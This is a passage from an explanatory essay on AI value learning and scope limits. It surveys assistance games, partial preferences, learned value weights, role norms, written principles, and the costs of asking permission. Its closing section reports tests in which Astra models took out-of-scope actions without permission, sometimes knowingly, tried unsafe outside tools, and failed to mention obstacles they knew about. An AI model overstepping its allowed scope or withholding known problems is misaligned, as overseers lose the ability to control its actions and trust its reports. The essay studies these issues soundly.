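Some houses are also much more likely than others. Walls usually continue in a straight line, so one correction can reveal the height of an entire wall. For some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation, the assistant needs to know very little about the goal.

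The game also avoids most of the other obstacles to ranking world-states. Only blocks affect the score, so the description of the goal can't omit anything that matters. The person and the assistant describe the world in the same terms, the goal never changes, and a mistake usually loses one point and takes one action to undo. The person also knows exactly what the finished house should look like, because the researchers gave her the plan. The experiment is good evidence that a system can plan well while uncertain which of a vast number of possible goals a person has, but it doesn't test whether a system could learn a goal that the person has never fully imagined.

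Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to chatbots. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. For a programming task, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user might never notice. A task like "make the town a better place to live" would be harder to judge, because very different worlds could fit that description and the judge would have to supply its own ranking of them.

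### Building a ranking out of small judgements

Stuart Armstrong has proposed building a utility function over whole histories of the world from much smaller judgements, which he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison, such as a resident's judgement that her town is better with its clinic open than closed, together with the mental model she used to make it. If she was picturing the town this year, with no hospital across the river, her comparison applies only to towns like that.

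People also have preferences about their preferences. The resident may wish she cared more about people on the far bank, or think her calm judgements should count more than her angry ones. Armstrong's procedure sorts partial preferences by how abstract they are and combines the most abstract first, updating the procedure itself after each level. If the resident trusts her calm judgements more, the system gives them more weight when it later combines her views on the clinic and a tax cut.

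This plan takes account of Savage's small worlds, since it uses only comparisons that people can make and records what they were imagining when they made them. Its critics argue that most of the difficulty lies in the individual steps. To extract a partial preference, a system must work out which mental model a person was using and translate that model into its own description of the world, and nobody has a reliable method for either.

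The top-down order is also risky because people often endorse general principles that would be disastrous if a system applied them literally. Someone who says that all living things matter equally has probably not considered bacteria. The procedure would apply her principle before her judgements about people, so one careless statement could change everything below it.

Critics also think the plan relies too much on parts designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features, then got better results from large networks that learned their own. Some people take this as a reason for optimism, arguing that extending someone's values to new cases is ordinary generalisation, which AI developers have to solve anyway. A system could find several reasonable ways to extend a person's answers, construct cases where these give different results, and ask the person about those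 cases.

But the person's answers become unreliable where the system needs them most. People who agree about everyday matters can disagree sharply about trolley problems or visions of utopia, and they may contradict themselves, as people did about the controversial kidney patients.

### Learning a few values and their weights

Another approach starts from a short list of values. In the 2026 work on learning value systems mentioned earlier, Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and his co-authors have a program learn how far each option promotes each value and how much weight a person gives that value. A traveller might pay $2 more for a route that saves 20 minutes, but not $5 more. If time and money are all that matter to her, saving a minute is worth between 10 and 25 cents to her.

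Separating the values from their weights makes disagreement easier to understand. Two travellers can agree about which route is faster and differ only in how much they care about speed. A planner can also show each traveller the weights it has estimated for her, which she can correct more easily than she could correct a neural network.

The learned weights cover only the trade-offs in the drivers' route choices. If the same planner also controlled the traffic lights, saving drivers a minute could make a crossing more dangerous for schoolchildren. The route choices contain no information about how to weigh drivers' time against the children's safety, and the data include no choices by the children.

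### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that people have complete preferences, propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people affected by the system would negotiate and agree on these standards.

Human professions already work this way to some extent. A pharmacist can check for dangerous drug combinations and keep her patients' records private without knowing what kind of society they want. People also agree more easily about a role than about outcomes. Two residents who disagree about the bridge may still agree that the town clerk must not lose petitions against it.

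The norms of existing roles are suited to human abilities, though. A rule that lets the clerk write to residents about council business does little harm when she can write 20 letters a day. An AI system in the same role could send every resident a letter designed to persuade that particular person. People would have to revise the norms as systems became more capable. To do that well, they would need to foresee the effects of the new abilities or notice them in time.

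### Written principles

AI companies also write down how their systems should behave, as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In a method Anthropic described in 2022, a language model uses a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and engineers train a reward model on these judgements. This is still preference learning, but the comparisons come from a language model's reading of written principles.

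Written principles let designers state requirements directly instead of hoping that a learner will infer them from thousands of choices. Outsiders can also read the principles and object to them. But a principle such as "avoid serious harm" leaves a system to decide what counts as harm and how to weigh it against other principles. In familiar situations, the system can draw on much human writing about similar cases. If it has to choose between two new ways of running an economy, it needs some ranking of the results to follow the principle, because almost any plan will harm someone.

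### When a narrow task has wide effects

A common objection to all these proposals is that limiting a system's task doesn't limit the effects of its actions. Suppose the clinic asks an AI system to shorten its waiting times. If the system can only rearrange appointments, it needs to know which cases are urgent and when patients are free. If it can also write to patients, it could shorten the queue by discouraging them from coming, including some who are seriously ill. If it can influence the council, it could bring in nurses who would otherwise have worked at the school.

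The task is the same in each case, but more of the residents' preferences become relevant as the system's abilities grow. To choose the best way to shorten a queue, a system that could change almost anything would need to know about almost everything people value. Narrow value learning that worked in every possible situation would therefore be the same as ambitious value learning.

Defenders of narrow systems can reply that a system doesn't have to find the best possible way to do its task. The clinic could tell it to use only the appointment book and to ask before doing anything else. Such limits may be easier to learn than a ranking of whole states, because they usually concern actions, which people can describe in advance, rather than outcomes. The system has to learn only whether an action is permitted, not how much better one outcome is than another, and it can stop and ask when it is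 unsure. A list of permitted actions can also be far shorter than a list of everything in the world that the system should leave unchanged.

Asking for permission interrupts the user. Suppose a system considers 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are out of scope, and asks about each one it flags. It flags 99% of the out-of-scope actions but also 5% of the permitted ones. Its user then gets about 59 questions a day, and the system still takes an out-of-scope action once every ten days on average. Across 100,000 users, that is 10,000 such actions a day. Making the system less cautious would mean fewer questions but let more of these actions through.

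Searching for the most effective plan makes these errors more likely to matter, as it did with overrated chatbot answers. If forbidden shortcuts work better than permitted methods, the system will tend to choose a shortcut that its check has wrongly approved.

Actions that are each permitted can also add up to a result nobody would have approved. If every clinic in the country used the same appointment system, a slight tendency to favour patients who reply quickly could change who gets treated, even if every booking followed the rules. Preventing this would require someone to monitor the overall results and decide which are acceptable.

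### Do current systems stay within their limits?

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which the model gives up when it meets an obstacle (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

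The successor to GPT-6 Astra was not clearly better at this kind of test. OpenAI found that the new model performed similarly on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention obstacles it knew about (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Some evidence suggests that the results of scope tests carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents get around explicit refusals, exceed their permissions or break the principles of the Model Spec. In one study, models that did better in testing also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI still calls such tests proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, and how well the results apply to unfamiliar situations remains an open question.

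A system can also recognise a limit and still cross it. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, run without OpenAI's standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. More examples of out-of-scope actions would not have been enough to stop it in those cases, because it had already identified the boundary correctly.
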